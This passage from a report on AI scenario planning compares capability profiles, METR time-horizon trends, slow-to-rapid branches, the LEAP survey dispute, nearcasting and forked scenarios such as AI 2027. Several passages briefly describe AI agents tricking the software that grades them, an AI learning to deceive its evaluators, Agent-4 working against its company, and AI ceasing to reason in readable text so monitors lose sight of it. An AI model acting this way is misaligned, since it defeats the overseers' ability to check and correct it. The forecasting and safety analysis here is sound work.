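Many people expect the gaps to close, and a common argument is that once AI can do AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, disputes this. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she gave four reasons why AI might keep improving and still be poor at important things.

Toner's first reason is that some work is easy to check. Developers can train AI by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. Nobody can judge a business strategy until years later, and even a plan for a child's summer is hard to score because it combines camps, dates and friends. The second reason is that the context for some work is easier to give to an AI. A programmer can paste in a whole codebase, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to know which guidance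 is out of date and whom to call for an exception.

Some systems, such as those used by the military or on public websites, also face people trying to trick them, while a scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed. Lastly, much work is physical, including some that looks purely mental. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his own experiments, and Toner doubts that an AI that has never tinkered could advise him as well as an experienced lab scientist can.

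Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at everything, and that uneven AI could be very disruptive in the meantime. The disagreement is over whether the uneven period will last long enough to matter. Scenario writers lose little by ignoring the gaps in AI's abilities if automated research closes them all within months. But if that takes ten years, the order in which abilities arrive will determine who gains power and who loses a job. Toner's examples are mostly anecdotes, and specific failures tend to become outdated quickly. The argument about checking has the most evidence.

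### How far apart the domains are

To test whether its time horizon for software was typical, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Hobbs and colleagues extended the resulting trends to mid-2030, assuming that each continues unchanged. The last column of the table shows their results.

| Domain | Longest task at 50% success, 2025 | Doubling time | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 2 hours | 2.9 months | Over a month |
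| Software | 2.3 hours | 7 months | 24 days |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | Over a month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 2 days |
| Self-driving | 1.6 hours | 20 months | 1 day |

A single scale can easily accommodate a domain that lags by a steady amount. METR found that time horizons for using a computer were about 50 times shorter than for software but were growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. A scenario writer can say in one sentence that AI uses a computer about as well as it wrote software two years earlier. A fixed lag doesn't work for self-driving, which was improving more slowly than software and so falls further behind each year.

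The table also shows how much a profile for 2030 can depend on the assumed doubling time. Computer use starts 76 times behind software and overtakes it, but only because Hobbs and colleagues used software's long-run doubling time of seven months. METR's post gives about four months for the period since 2024, and at that rate software would stay ahead. METR warned that its data outside software were noisy and that benchmarks tend to cover the kinds of work that are easiest for AI, so the true spread is probably wider.

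Gaps in AI capability within software are as large as those between domains. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On typical tasks inside AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than on METR's. The time horizons for these two kinds of programming therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own staff would make the gap much larger.

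Redwood attributes this partly to how easily the work can be checked. Developers can train the AI on tasks that are easy to check, and the AI can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them. A bad decision along the way does little harm. In Redwood's trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on very large software projects. On a hard AI research task, it made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

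Redwood thinks this sort of judgement comes mainly from pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, two companies with the same effective compute could produce models with different strengths, depending on how they divided it between pretraining and practice on checkable tasks. This would be a problem for any forecasting model that derives every ability from one quantity.

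Evidence from later in 2026 fits the same pattern. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, while the best horizon on METR's ordinary tasks was about 12 hours. METR has since warned that its older tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results for publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results cover only two tasks and don't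 track change over time, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing.

Mathematics suits AI about as well as any domain could, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science reported rapid progress in robotics but also data shortages and hardware limits, and it expected conventional robots to remain the most common kind in the near term. On the OECD's scale, mathematics shares the problem-solving indicator with other work. An olympiad gold medal would suggest a high score on that indicator, while a failure to choose a sensible experiment would suggest a low one.

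### Two profiles with the same average

This example uses two invented futures for 2029 and a scale of AI capability on which 1 means of little use, 3 means equal to a competent professional, and 5 means better than any expert.

| Domain | Coding ahead | Persuasion ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 1 |
| Biology | 3 | 3 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

If AI's coding ability is ahead of its other capabilities, the first danger is that attackers find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The government might start by giving hospitals and power companies early access to the AI so they can find the flaws themselves. If persuasion is ahead instead, the first danger is fraud and voter manipulation. Early access to a coding tool would be useless against these, and the money would be better spent on ways for people to confirm whom they are talking to.

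AI is at level 3 in biology in both futures, but the government faces a different problem in each. Suppose it wants a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. If coding is ahead, AI may soon speed up AI research and reach a higher level in biology within months, so the law is urgent. If persuasion is ahead, there may be more time, but opponents could use AI to turn the public against the law. The government might want to pass it before AI gets that persuasive.

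The coding-ahead future is also less likely to stay at an average of 3, because only coding contributes much to building better AI. Reporting only the average therefore hides which of the two futures is about to accelerate.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks the same question about whole societies and describes three paths. In the first, AI has modest effects until automated research suddenly produces superintelligence, so people should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. In the second, AI agents first drive rapid economic growth, bringing unemployment and new concentrations of wealth, and governments need rules for those agents before superintelligence arrives. In the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, which could mislead them on a large scale or help them handle later developments.

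Forethought also thinks people can influence the order, for example by investing early in AI that helps governments negotiate. The main objection is that the sudden path leaves no time for this, since superintelligence would arrive before other uses of AI had spread. Forethought replies that technologies rarely advance in such large jumps and that existing AI already seems close to transforming some fields. METR later reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the sudden path more plausible, though AI is already transforming at least one field, programming.

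### When to use a profile

A single scale is good enough when the decision depends on the general pace of AI development, such as how many power stations to build for data centres. It also works when the gaps between domains are steady, or when only one domain matters, in which case the scale should measure that domain. For example, officials planning cyber defences can track AI's skill at finding software flaws rather than its average capability across domains.

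Averages mislead most when a job needs several abilities at once. The lowest of AI's levels in those abilities is then a better guide to whether it can do the job. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* points out that a system is only as good as its worst component, so an AI that reads medical images badly can't replace a doctor however much medicine it knows. In the example above, a sales engineer who must write software and win over customers would be hard to replace in either future, because AI is at level 1 in one of the two skills. Similarly, METR suggests that the date when AI research is automated will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

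Profiles take work to write and to read. Nine indicators with five levels each allow almost two million combinations, and the 12 profiles that Hobbs and colleagues present illustrate only a few of them. Someone has to justify every score, and readers have to remember how the futures differ. The scores also look more exact than they are. Hobbs and colleagues call theirs hypothetical, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 3 from a 4 for vision in 2030. Adding up levels, as in the totals above, makes this false precision worse, because the step from 2 to 3 in language may not equal the same step in robotics.

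A writer can easily test whether a profile is worth including. The writer swaps the levels of the two or three domains that matter most to the decision, keeping the average the same, and asks the officials what they would now do first. If their answer doesn't change, a single scale is enough.

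## Choosing slow, medium, fast and plateau branches

A scenario set needs several contrasting versions of AI, whether the writer describes each with a single level or with a profile. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought AI in 2030 could plausibly be anywhere from about as capable as in 2025 to more capable than people. A set of three to five scenarios has to cover that range with a few branches, usually called something like slow, moderate and rapid. These names don't refer to the same capabilities in every set. In software, for example, AI in the British government's slowest branch can do roughly as much as AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's moderate one.

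### Three ways to divide the range

The most common method is to choose a horizon year and describe several states AI might be in by then. The Government Office for Science does this with its three trajectories to 2030, ranging from AI that outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These branches are easy to compare, and anyone can judge in 2030 which came closest.

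Scenarios can reach the same AI capabilities in 2030 for different reasons, and those reasons affect what happens next. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slowest trajectory, but with different causes. In Slow Burn, the causes include poor data for specialised work and the limits of existing AI designs, so AI may need a fundamentally new design before it improves much further. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict cuts the supply of chips, so progress could pick up again soon after the conflict ends.

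A writer can instead start from causes, as Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) do in *Advanced AI*, the full text of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. In their Plateau, AI companies have already used the good data on the internet, so extra computing power adds little. Agents learn to trick the software that grades their practice tasks instead of mastering them, and investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. Readers can then watch for signs of a plateau, such as cancelled data centres or agents that fail at work despite passing every test.

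The causes in a scenario don't settle how capable AI becomes. In the Plateau scenario, the outcome depends on a single training run that starts in 2027 and uses five times as much computing power as any public model before it. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, so the plateau is real, and AI shares plunge. In the other, the run produces a leap in capability, a rival releases an equally good model for anyone to download, and criminals use altered copies for automated hacking.

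The remaining method is to pick points from an existing forecast. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. A writer could use those years as the arrival dates in an early, a middle and a late branch, so that the gaps between branches reflect the forecasters' uncertainty rather than the writer's taste.

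But the dates don't explain why AI arrives early or late, and all three would move whenever the panel changed its mind. The method also doesn't work for a set that ends in 2030, because even the early branch arrives nine years later. None of the four sets compared below uses it.

### Four sets, branch by branch

Hobbs and colleagues describe both states and causes. They also use a simple rule to estimate the length of task AI could complete in mid-2030. Progress Continues extends the 2025 trends unchanged. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates it takes 10% less time. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. For software tasks, this length starts at 2.3 hours and reaches 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

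The calculation treats these days and months as round-the-clock work. It counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which is more than four months in an ordinary job. The 24 days in Progress Continues come to about 580 hours, or over 14 working weeks. The British middle trajectory describes tasks that take an experienced person "a month or longer", presumably at normal working hours, so comparing the two requires converting one of them first.

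The table compares the branches of all four sets. The stories by Özcan and colleagues end in 2029, and the Plateau row describes the ending in which the big training run disappoints.

| Branch | What AI can do by 2030 | Why progress slows or speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Stalls | Much the same as in 2025: short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help | Larger models stop bringing gains, or data, chips or money run short, and no major new idea appears |
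| Progress Slows | Well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days | Researchers have already found the easy improvements, and investors see lower returns |
| Progress Continues | Many digital tasks that take a professional a month, with people setting the direction | Larger models, training in reasoning and new algorithms keep bringing gains |
| Progress Accelerates | Most or all cognitive work at human level or better | The same gains continue, with new breakthroughs and growing help from AI itself |
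| Government Office for Science: Trajectory 1 | Better than experts at software, weaker than skilled people at open-ended work | Chips and good data run short, and existing designs reach their limits |
| Trajectory 2 | Most tasks that a remote worker could do | Larger models, more efficient algorithms and better supporting software |
| Trajectory 3 | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Automated AI research speeds up further AI research |
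| Özcan and colleagues: Plateau | Useful assistants that run on phones and laptops, but unreliable on long tasks | Data runs out, agents trick their graders, and investors withdraw |
| Big AI | Complex work towards goals that people set, under human oversight | AI gets more time to "think", and American companies have plenty of computing power |
| Forecasting Research Institute: Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | No stated cause |
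| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | No stated cause |
| Rapid | Better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks; years of research take months or days | No stated cause |

Leaving out causes suits a survey because respondents who expect a data shortage and those who expect a war over chips can both choose the slow scenario. A ministry using the institute's scenarios for planning would have to add its own causes and warning signs.

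The three British trajectories correspond closely to the OECD's Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, but the British set has no equivalent of Progress Stalls.

The resemblance between sets is weak evidence that their branches are the right ones, because the writers have read and advised each other. The Government Office for Science lists Hamish Hobbs, who led the drafting of the OECD paper, among the experts it thanks for review or advice. The phrase "precision but little adaptability", which the British slow trajectory uses to describe the repetitive work done by factory robots, also appears in the institute's slow scenario.

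### A plateau or a slower climb

The slowest branch matters most for plans that rely on AI getting better. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025, though companies still build new products with it and more people use it. In the Government Office for Science's slowest trajectory, AI improves a great deal, since even the lowest score on the office's 1-to-5 capability scale means AI "substantially more capable" than in 2026.

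Suppose a tax office plans to halve the number of staff who check AI-written letters by 2030 because it expects AI to make fewer mistakes by then. AI is more reliable than in 2026 in all five British scenarios, so the plan could pass every test and still fail if AI stopped improving. A plateau branch would reveal that the plan depends on further improvement. It would also show officials which problems they will face as existing AI spreads, even if AI stops improving.

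Hobbs and colleagues use two historical comparisons to illustrate the difference between a plateau and a slowdown. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery continued after the 1960s but slowed, because researchers had already found the ones that were easy to find with existing methods. The comparisons make the two branches easier to picture, but they aren't evidence about which one AI will follow, because Hobbs and colleagues chose each example to fit its branch.

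The case against a complete plateau is fairly strong. Hobbs and colleagues accept that researchers will probably find some better algorithms by 2030, and that even disappointing returns from larger models would bring some improvement. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The consulted experts expected capabilities between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though some thought a stall plausible.

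A plateau branch also needs a starting date. By February 2026, AI had already passed the four-hour software tasks of Progress Stalls, but that only rules out a plateau at the 2025 level. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop improving. On their figures, if the length of software tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months until the end of 2027, it would reach about 37 hours. That is not far below the 48 hours of Progress Slows, so the two branches would look similar in 2030, even though AI would still be improving in Progress Slows and would have stopped more than two years earlier in the plateau branch.

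A writer can keep a plateau branch current by defining it as no further improvement in AI capability after the set's publication date. Planners can then use the branch to test whether a plan works with existing AI, without having to agree on a numerical level for the plateau.

### The dispute over the slow scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute first presented its three scenarios to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly forecast AI progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that respondents had no slower option.

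In the slow scenario, AI can write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major record label's, and it can book a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent. The survey also required AI to do the work for no more than a 2025 professional's salary and, in most cases, at least as reliably as the professional. Bouchard considered this AGI or close to it, and suspected that putting it at the bottom of the scale would make people expect more progress than they otherwise would, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

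One of the report's authors replied that the survey asked which scenario would match reality best. Someone who expects no progress can still choose the slow scenario as the nearest of the three. The author also said the question was not meant to capture extreme outcomes, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

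Readers disagreed enormously about the same few paragraphs. Some respondents thought AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), a blog post about the same question, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. Part of the disagreement arises because the scenario combines several kinds of work. AI has since progressed enough on software to make the day-long freelance jobs look modest. Household robots are harder, and when Bouchard checked in December 2025, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable one until mid-2032.

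The institute's reply addresses the missing option but not anchoring. Respondents may understand that "slow" includes a plateau and still give it too little weight, because the description they read is of something much more capable. Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute as evidence that wording matters. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as odds, after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. People find very small probabilities unusually hard to judge, so the effect on a choice between three scenarios is probably far smaller. The institute could measure it by giving half the panel a fourth option.

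A fourth option would also make the answers more useful. In the institute's later survey of economists, the 39% for slow progress covers everything from a complete stall to a world almost halfway to the moderate scenario. A ministry worried about a plateau can't tell how much of that 39% is for a plateau. A reader of Bouchard's post suggested defining the slow scenario as no significant improvement since 2025, which would also save respondents from having to agree on what AI could already do.

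### A predicted vote is not a probability

A more technical problem is that the panel's question asked respondents to predict a vote, specifically "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress. The institute's report originally presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress rather than the predicted share of votes.

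The two numbers can be far apart. In this invented example, two forecasters disagree about rapid progress but predict the same vote.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 5% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 75% | 75% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 10% | 20% |
| Average share expected | 23% | 23% |

Forecaster A's average is (0.20 × 75%) + (0.80 × 10%) = 23%. Forecaster B's is (0.05 × 75%) + (0.95 × 20%), also about 23%. B thinks rapid progress is much less likely than A does, but expects more panellists to see it when it hasn't happened. Nobody could work out the probability each forecaster gives to rapid progress, 20% for A and 5% for B, from the answers alone.

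The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, the institute uses squared error, which rewards a forecaster for giving the average. If it used absolute error, A should answer 10% and B 20%, because those are the shares they think most likely. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and titotal suspects that many gave the probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. The published averages therefore probably mix answers to different questions.

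By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that in 2030 they can count the votes and score everyone's forecast, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. They also argued that a panellist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast how the others will vote.

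Both are good reasons to ask about the vote, but the answer still isn't a probability. titotal recommends asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then asking which one the panel will choose most often, or what share will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid. The institute could then score the forecasts about the panel, and readers would also know what the experts themselves believe. The mistake affected only one of the report's 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress as a whole.

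### Whether to give branches probabilities

The institute's survey on the economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, did ask for probabilities. Every group, including the economists, thought rapid progress was the least likely. On average, superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and slow progress 45.0%, while the public gave rapid progress 18.1% and slow progress 40.8%.

These figures are respondents' estimates of the chance that an expert panel would judge a scenario the best match, and the panel might be wrong. In titotal's example, someone sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. They think a panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time when it happened, and wrongly report it 20% of the time when it didn't. That person should put the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" at 36%.

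Averages also hide wide disagreement. Among the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the middle half of the answers for slow progress ran from 16.5% to 60%. A planner who uses the average should check whether the plan would change at either end of that range.

Probabilities make sense only if the branches don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. The institute meets this condition by asking for the closest match. The OECD and British sets don't. Hobbs and colleagues warn that their scenarios don't cover every plausible future, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix its scenarios or move from one to another. Adding percentages to either set would give false precision unless its writers first redrew the branches.

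Planners often don't need an exact probability. Suppose an emergency plan costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage if progress is rapid, and nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of rapid progress is above 5%, and all three groups' averages given here are well above that. If the plan cost £40 million, the threshold would be 20%. The economists' 14% would then count against buying it, but an official who mistook the panel's 23% vote for a probability would buy it.

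Forecasters can also estimate what would happen in each branch and leave readers to judge how likely that branch is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey of the panel on dangers such as large losses from cybercrime. Respondents answered many of the questions on the assumption that a particular AI progress scenario had occurred. A reader who thinks rapid progress very unlikely can still use the answers for the other scenarios.

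### Branches that arrive after 2040

Most scenario sets stop in 2030, but the LEAP panel's median date for AGI, under its strict definition, is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel puts the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying its conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. There is a 20% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by 2100. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

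A slow branch that ends in 2030 therefore covers several very different futures. AI might improve steadily and become AGI in 2045, stall for thirty years until somebody finds a new design, or never become AGI.

The existing sets contain only hints of these futures. Some experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues expected slow progress to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates in later decades. The OECD paper also calculates when its trend for software would reach that level. The date is 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, 2034 if each is 3% faster, and 2037 if there is no acceleration. Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates can thus reach the same level several years apart, which a reader who sees only the scenarios for 2030 might not realise.

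The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario. In Slow Burn, a new kind of AI might appear after years of little progress and surprise institutions, or institutions might have used the extra time to prepare. The outlook covers a late breakthrough in only a few sentences and ends ten years before the panel's median date.

The best argument for leaving out later arrivals is that the panel may be too cautious. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the Forecasting Research Institute had closed the survey. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, only slightly earlier than the experts'. That the panel underestimated progress on software tasks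 is a reason to expect AGI sooner than 2050, though it doesn't show that the panel is equally wrong about AI that can outperform professionals in every office job at an affordable price.

Late branches are worth including for decisions with long-lasting effects. Suppose a government decides in 2027 to build a power station for data centres, which will open in 2037 and run for forty years. If AGI arrives in 2045, demand for electricity may soar when the station is eight years old. If AI progress stalls permanently, the station may have too few customers for decades. A slow scenario that ends in 2030 is no help with this decision, because it ends seven years before the station opens. Two continuations of that scenario to 2060, one with AGI in 2045 and one without it, would at least show officials how the station's prospects depend on whether AGI arrives.

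## Holding the arrival date fixed to study other questions

Branches that differ in pace show how much a decision depends on pace, but they are a poor way to study anything else. If a set's fast branch has both more unemployment and a weaker government than its slow one, a reader can't tell how much of that unemployment a stronger government would have prevented. A writer can isolate the government's effect by giving both branches the same AI in the same year and changing only the government.

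Holding the arrival date fixed creates a controlled comparison, except that the writer has to supply the results as well as the conditions. The Government Office for Science similarly leaves policy intervention out of its scenarios so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change.

### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, named one version of this method in 2022. He wanted to fund work on the risks of AI but found that many actions would help under one theory of the future and do harm under another. To choose among these actions, he had to answer questions such as how likely AI is to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Such questions are hard to answer about a technology that might be decades away.

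He proposed answering them as if transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He called this nearcasting, after the "nowcasts" that estimate who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting who will win on the actual day.

Karnofsky thought a nearcast would be a useful starting point, because an analyst who knows what to do in a familiar world can then ask how the real future is likely to differ. If AI arrives soon, the world will probably still look familiar and people will have little time to think, so preparing for that case is especially valuable. Analysts could also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their answers changed. He expected to learn more this way than by refining a single answer about a world thirty years off, though he didn't claim that repeating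 the exercise was a good way to get feedback.

His own nearcast concerns a fictional company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to believe they could, within about a year, build AI able to automate scientific research. They train it on many different tasks by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and nobody understands much of what happens inside it. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one.

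Much of this set-up came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose analysis found a major risk of AI taking over unless developers took specific precautions. An AI rewarded for pleasing its evaluators may learn to deceive them, so good test results wouldn't prove that it was safe. Karnofsky used Magma to ask what a company could do about this in the months available, and when it should deploy an AI whose safety was uncertain. The fixed details make such questions easier to answer. For example, Magma has time for a safety test that takes three months, but not for one that takes three years.

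The main objection is that people reason badly about hypothetical futures. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways later, but he thought the evidence against such reasoning was weak and that few people had tried it with modern forecasting methods. He also tried to rely on the broad features of a scenario rather than its details, much as one can predict decades of warming without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

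He also admitted that if the world still looks like today's when transformative AI is a year away, a very fast takeoff must follow, and he expected the real transition to be slower. The conclusions about Magma therefore depend partly on assuming a fast takeoff. Assuming 6 to 24 months of spare time is also generous, given how quickly rivals matched OpenAI's early language models.

One reader objected to the name "nearcasting". People who nowcast elections or the weather have a track record and soon find out whether they were right, while nearcasters have neither. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. The complaint is fair because "nearcasting" makes a supposition sound like a forecast. The alternative also describes the assumption better, since AI could arrive soon in a world already transformed by war, or much later in one that had hardly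 changed.

### Three levels of capability at Threshold 2030

On 30 and 31 October 2024, thirty economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston for a conference called Threshold 2030. Convergence Analysis, which researches AI scenarios, hosted it with the forecasting site Metaculus. The organisers described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked participants to set aside their own views about which was likely.

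- At the first level, AI is a stronger version of the chatbots of 2024 and still waits for people to direct it.
- At the second, it outperforms people on 95% of well-defined tasks but is worse at combining tasks, handling broad responsibilities and communicating with colleagues.
- At the third, it outperforms people at all cognitive work and could step into nearly any job.

On the first day, participants wrote separately about jobs, wages, prices, government and law at each level. On the second day, five groups drew diagrams of how AI might affect productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and the quality of life. A diagram might connect rules on testing AI-designed drugs to the length of clinical trials, and from there to productivity. The groups then used their diagrams to predict measurable quantities for 2030, assuming the third level.

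Participants also forecast what they actually believed would happen, and these forecasts were far less extreme. The written accounts of the third level described unemployment as high as 40%. In their forecasts for 2030, participants expected a 2% rise in global unemployment, 9% fewer programmers and 6% more doctors.

The two sets of answers can both be sincere. If someone gives the third level a 5% chance and thinks it would raise unemployment by 35 percentage points, that possibility adds only 1.75 points to the rise they should expect. Participants also thought AI would spread slowly, which would hold unemployment down in 2030 even if AI was very capable.

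That second explanation reveals a gap in the exercise. The three levels, like other scenarios that describe a single year, did not specify an arrival date, so participants who imagined different dates may have disagreed about unemployment without realising why. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked economists what would follow from rapid progress by 2030, and its survey has the same weakness.

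### One history with two endings

A writer can also let two stories share everything up to a chosen event. *AI 2027* splits in October 2027, when the safety team at OpenBrain, the story's leading company, suspects that OpenBrain's best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and chooses caution in the "slowdown" ending. Both endings begin with the same AI, the same chips and a Chinese rival two months behind, so a reader can focus on the decision.

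Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Because they chose the second ending for its outcome, the comparison can illustrate how a slowdown might succeed but not how often one would. They think slowing down was the better choice, but say that neither ending is a recommendation.

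The Centre for Future Generations gave scenarios that started alike the same opening text, up to the distinctive event that separated them. Its first draft of Arms Race assumed that competition between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. Outside experts argued that a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. The table compares the forks in three of its scenarios with the one in *AI 2027*.

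| Scenario | When the stories separate | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | October 2027 | Whether a committee lets a company keep using a suspect AI |
| Plateau | Mid 2027 | Whether a huge training run brings a leap in capability |
| Arms Race | Mid 2028 | Whether a dispute over Taiwan becomes a war |
| Diplomacy | Early 2029 | Whether research on controlling AI keeps up with its capabilities |

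Two of these forks are human decisions. The fork in Plateau is a fact about technology that changes the pace of progress, so it doesn't hold pace constant. In Diplomacy, a new AI accident or a change of president can't explain why the endings differ, because both include the same accident and the same agreement between Washington and Beijing. In the Centre for Future Generations' hopeful ending, researchers learn to detect when an AI is being deceptive. In its other ending, AI stops reasoning in readable text, so researchers lose one of their best ways to monitor it. A government can fund such research but can't ensure that it succeeds.

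Pace also affects which futures the set includes. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the two powers are in an arms race. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations with an arms race but no automated research, because it doubted that governments would treat slower AI as a security priority. That is a reasonable way to shorten the list, but nobody can use the resulting set to study an arms race during slow progress. Such a case is plausible, since the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, well before AI could automate much research.

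*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that AI much better than people is coming soon and compares four political responses. Countries might together build the means to halt AI development and eventually use them. The American government might race to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Governments might mostly leave companies alone. Rival countries might hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The agenda rates only the first response as low-risk on all three of loss of control, misuse and war.

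The institute already favoured a halt, so its ratings are better read as a summary of its reasoning than as independent evidence. The ratings also don't vary with the arrival date, although "soon" covers both the 2020s and the 2030s. Threats of sabotage work only while rivals can see and attack each other's AI projects. That is probably easy while training the best AI takes many thousands of advanced chips, but the institute accepts that this could change.

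### What comes in with the date

Fixing an arrival date also means assuming something about who is in charge, how much experience people have with AI and how long they have had to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists these assumptions in a table for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. Forethought describes the work as a rough note, so the table's entries are informed guesses.

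| Research automated by the end of | Who leads | Society's experience of AI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's top American companies | Little use outside the software industry, and no binding international agreement | Probably fast, through better software |
| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, but possibly a Chinese one | About a decade of using AI at least as good as today's | Probably slower |
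| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | Deeply integrated into the economy for years | Probably slower still |

Suppose a study fixes the arrival date at 2027 and concludes that persuading three American companies will achieve more than negotiating a treaty. That may be right, but it follows almost entirely from the date. By 2027, no one else has had time to overtake the three companies, and governments have not had time to negotiate a treaty. The finding is about early arrival, but readers could easily take it for a general lesson about companies and treaties.

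In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point by comparing 2028 with 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technologies would be familiar. By 2035 a financial crash might have ruined today's leading companies, and China might have invaded Taiwan. American export controls would have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and might have helped it get ahead. Ord notes that large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

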